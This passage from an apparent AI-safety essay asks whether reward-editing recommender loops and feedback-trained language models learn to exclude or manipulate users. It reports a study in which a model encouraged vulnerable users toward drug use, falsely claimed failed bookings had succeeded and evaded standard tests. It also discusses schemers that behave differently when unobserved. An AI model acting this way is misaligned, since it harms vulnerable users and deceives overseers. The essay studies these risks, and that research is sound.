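YouTube's agents can rewrite the reward that the recommender trains on. One of their changes added a signal for whether a user is actively engaging with the site, and raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%. The agents also tuned four of the reward's settings in two weeks using only live results, after engineers had tried for months without success.

An outer loop that edits the reward can pass on an incentive that ordinary training would not reveal. Suppose it edits a recommender's reward to give less weight to what an unhappy minority likes, some of them leave, and average satisfaction rises. If the outer loop uses an A/B test to select for average satisfaction, it keeps the new reward, and every later training step makes the recommender serve the minority worse. One test result can therefore change the direction of millions of small adjustments. I have seen no evidence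 that this has happened at YouTube.

*AgentX* (2026) describes a similar system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. In three weeks it turned 374 ideas into 10 launch-ready changes and increased the time users spent in the app by 0.561%. Its agents judge changes by live A/B tests, in which a poor result on certain guardrail metrics can block a change that does well on the main metric. An operator could guard against exclusion by making each user group's departure rate a guardrail metric.

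*AutoLR* (2026) leaves more of the decisions to people. Its agents do the research, coding and offline evaluation, while engineers decide which changes enter an A/B test and which reach all users. The engineers can stop a change that drives people away, provided their figures include the people who left.

### Language models that single out some users

A system has to recognise particular users before it can drive them away. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that language models can learn from feedback to recognise particular users. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users.

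In one scenario, people told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. A minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

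The researchers fixed the mix of users, so this experiment doesn't test a membership incentive. Learning to exclude people would also be harder than learning to manipulate them, because the reward for manipulating someone comes in the same conversation, while the reward for losing someone comes later, through an average over other people. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as 10 steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

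Another of their scenarios is closer to exclusion. The chatbot's attempts to book a ticket failed, and users tended to rate it badly if it mentioned the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes to talk people out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and discouraged people from booking instead. It had learned to get rid of requests that would have earned it bad ratings, much as a tutor might drop pupils who would lower its average.

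No published experiment appears to train the same system on both an averaged and a summed objective while letting it influence who stays. A simple one could simulate 200 users who tend to leave after curt answers, half of them hard to please. Researchers would reward one copy of a language model for each day's average satisfaction and another for each day's total. The training would have to cover many days, and the total would have to reflect the number of users still there, since a sum over a fixed batch would give both copies the same incentive. Under these formulas, the first copy should gain from being curt with the hard-to-please users, and the second should gain from being patient with them as long as their scores stay above zero. It is not known whether a model would discover either strategy.

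### What the trained system aims at

Even if training rewards exclusion, the resulting system may not aim at it. To predict which motivations training favours, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes first working out what a motivation would make a system do, then tracing how much those actions increase the motivation's influence on the system developers finally deploy. In an A/B test of average satisfaction, being curt with dissatisfied users helps a version survive, whatever its motivation.

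Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes three kinds of motivation that can fit training equally well. A *fitness-seeker* seeks influence over the deployed system, or a close cause of that influence, such as a good test result. A *schemer* seeks that influence as a means to something else. A *kludge* is a collection of other motivations that happen to produce the right behaviour, such as liking short answers and disliking repeated questions. A tutor with any of these could be equally curt with struggling pupils.

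If only A/B tests reward exclusion, I think a kludge is the most likely of the three. A few dozen bits of selection a year can favor some of the habits that training has already produced over others, but are unlikely to create a new long-term goal.

If the operator starts counting pupils who quit as zeros, a tutor with a kludge will stay curt, like the earlier tutor that had only picked up the habit. A fitness-seeker that knows about the change has a reason to become patient, and so does a schemer that still has tests to pass. To tell them apart, the operator would need to see what the tutor does when it believes that no further test depends on its behaviour.
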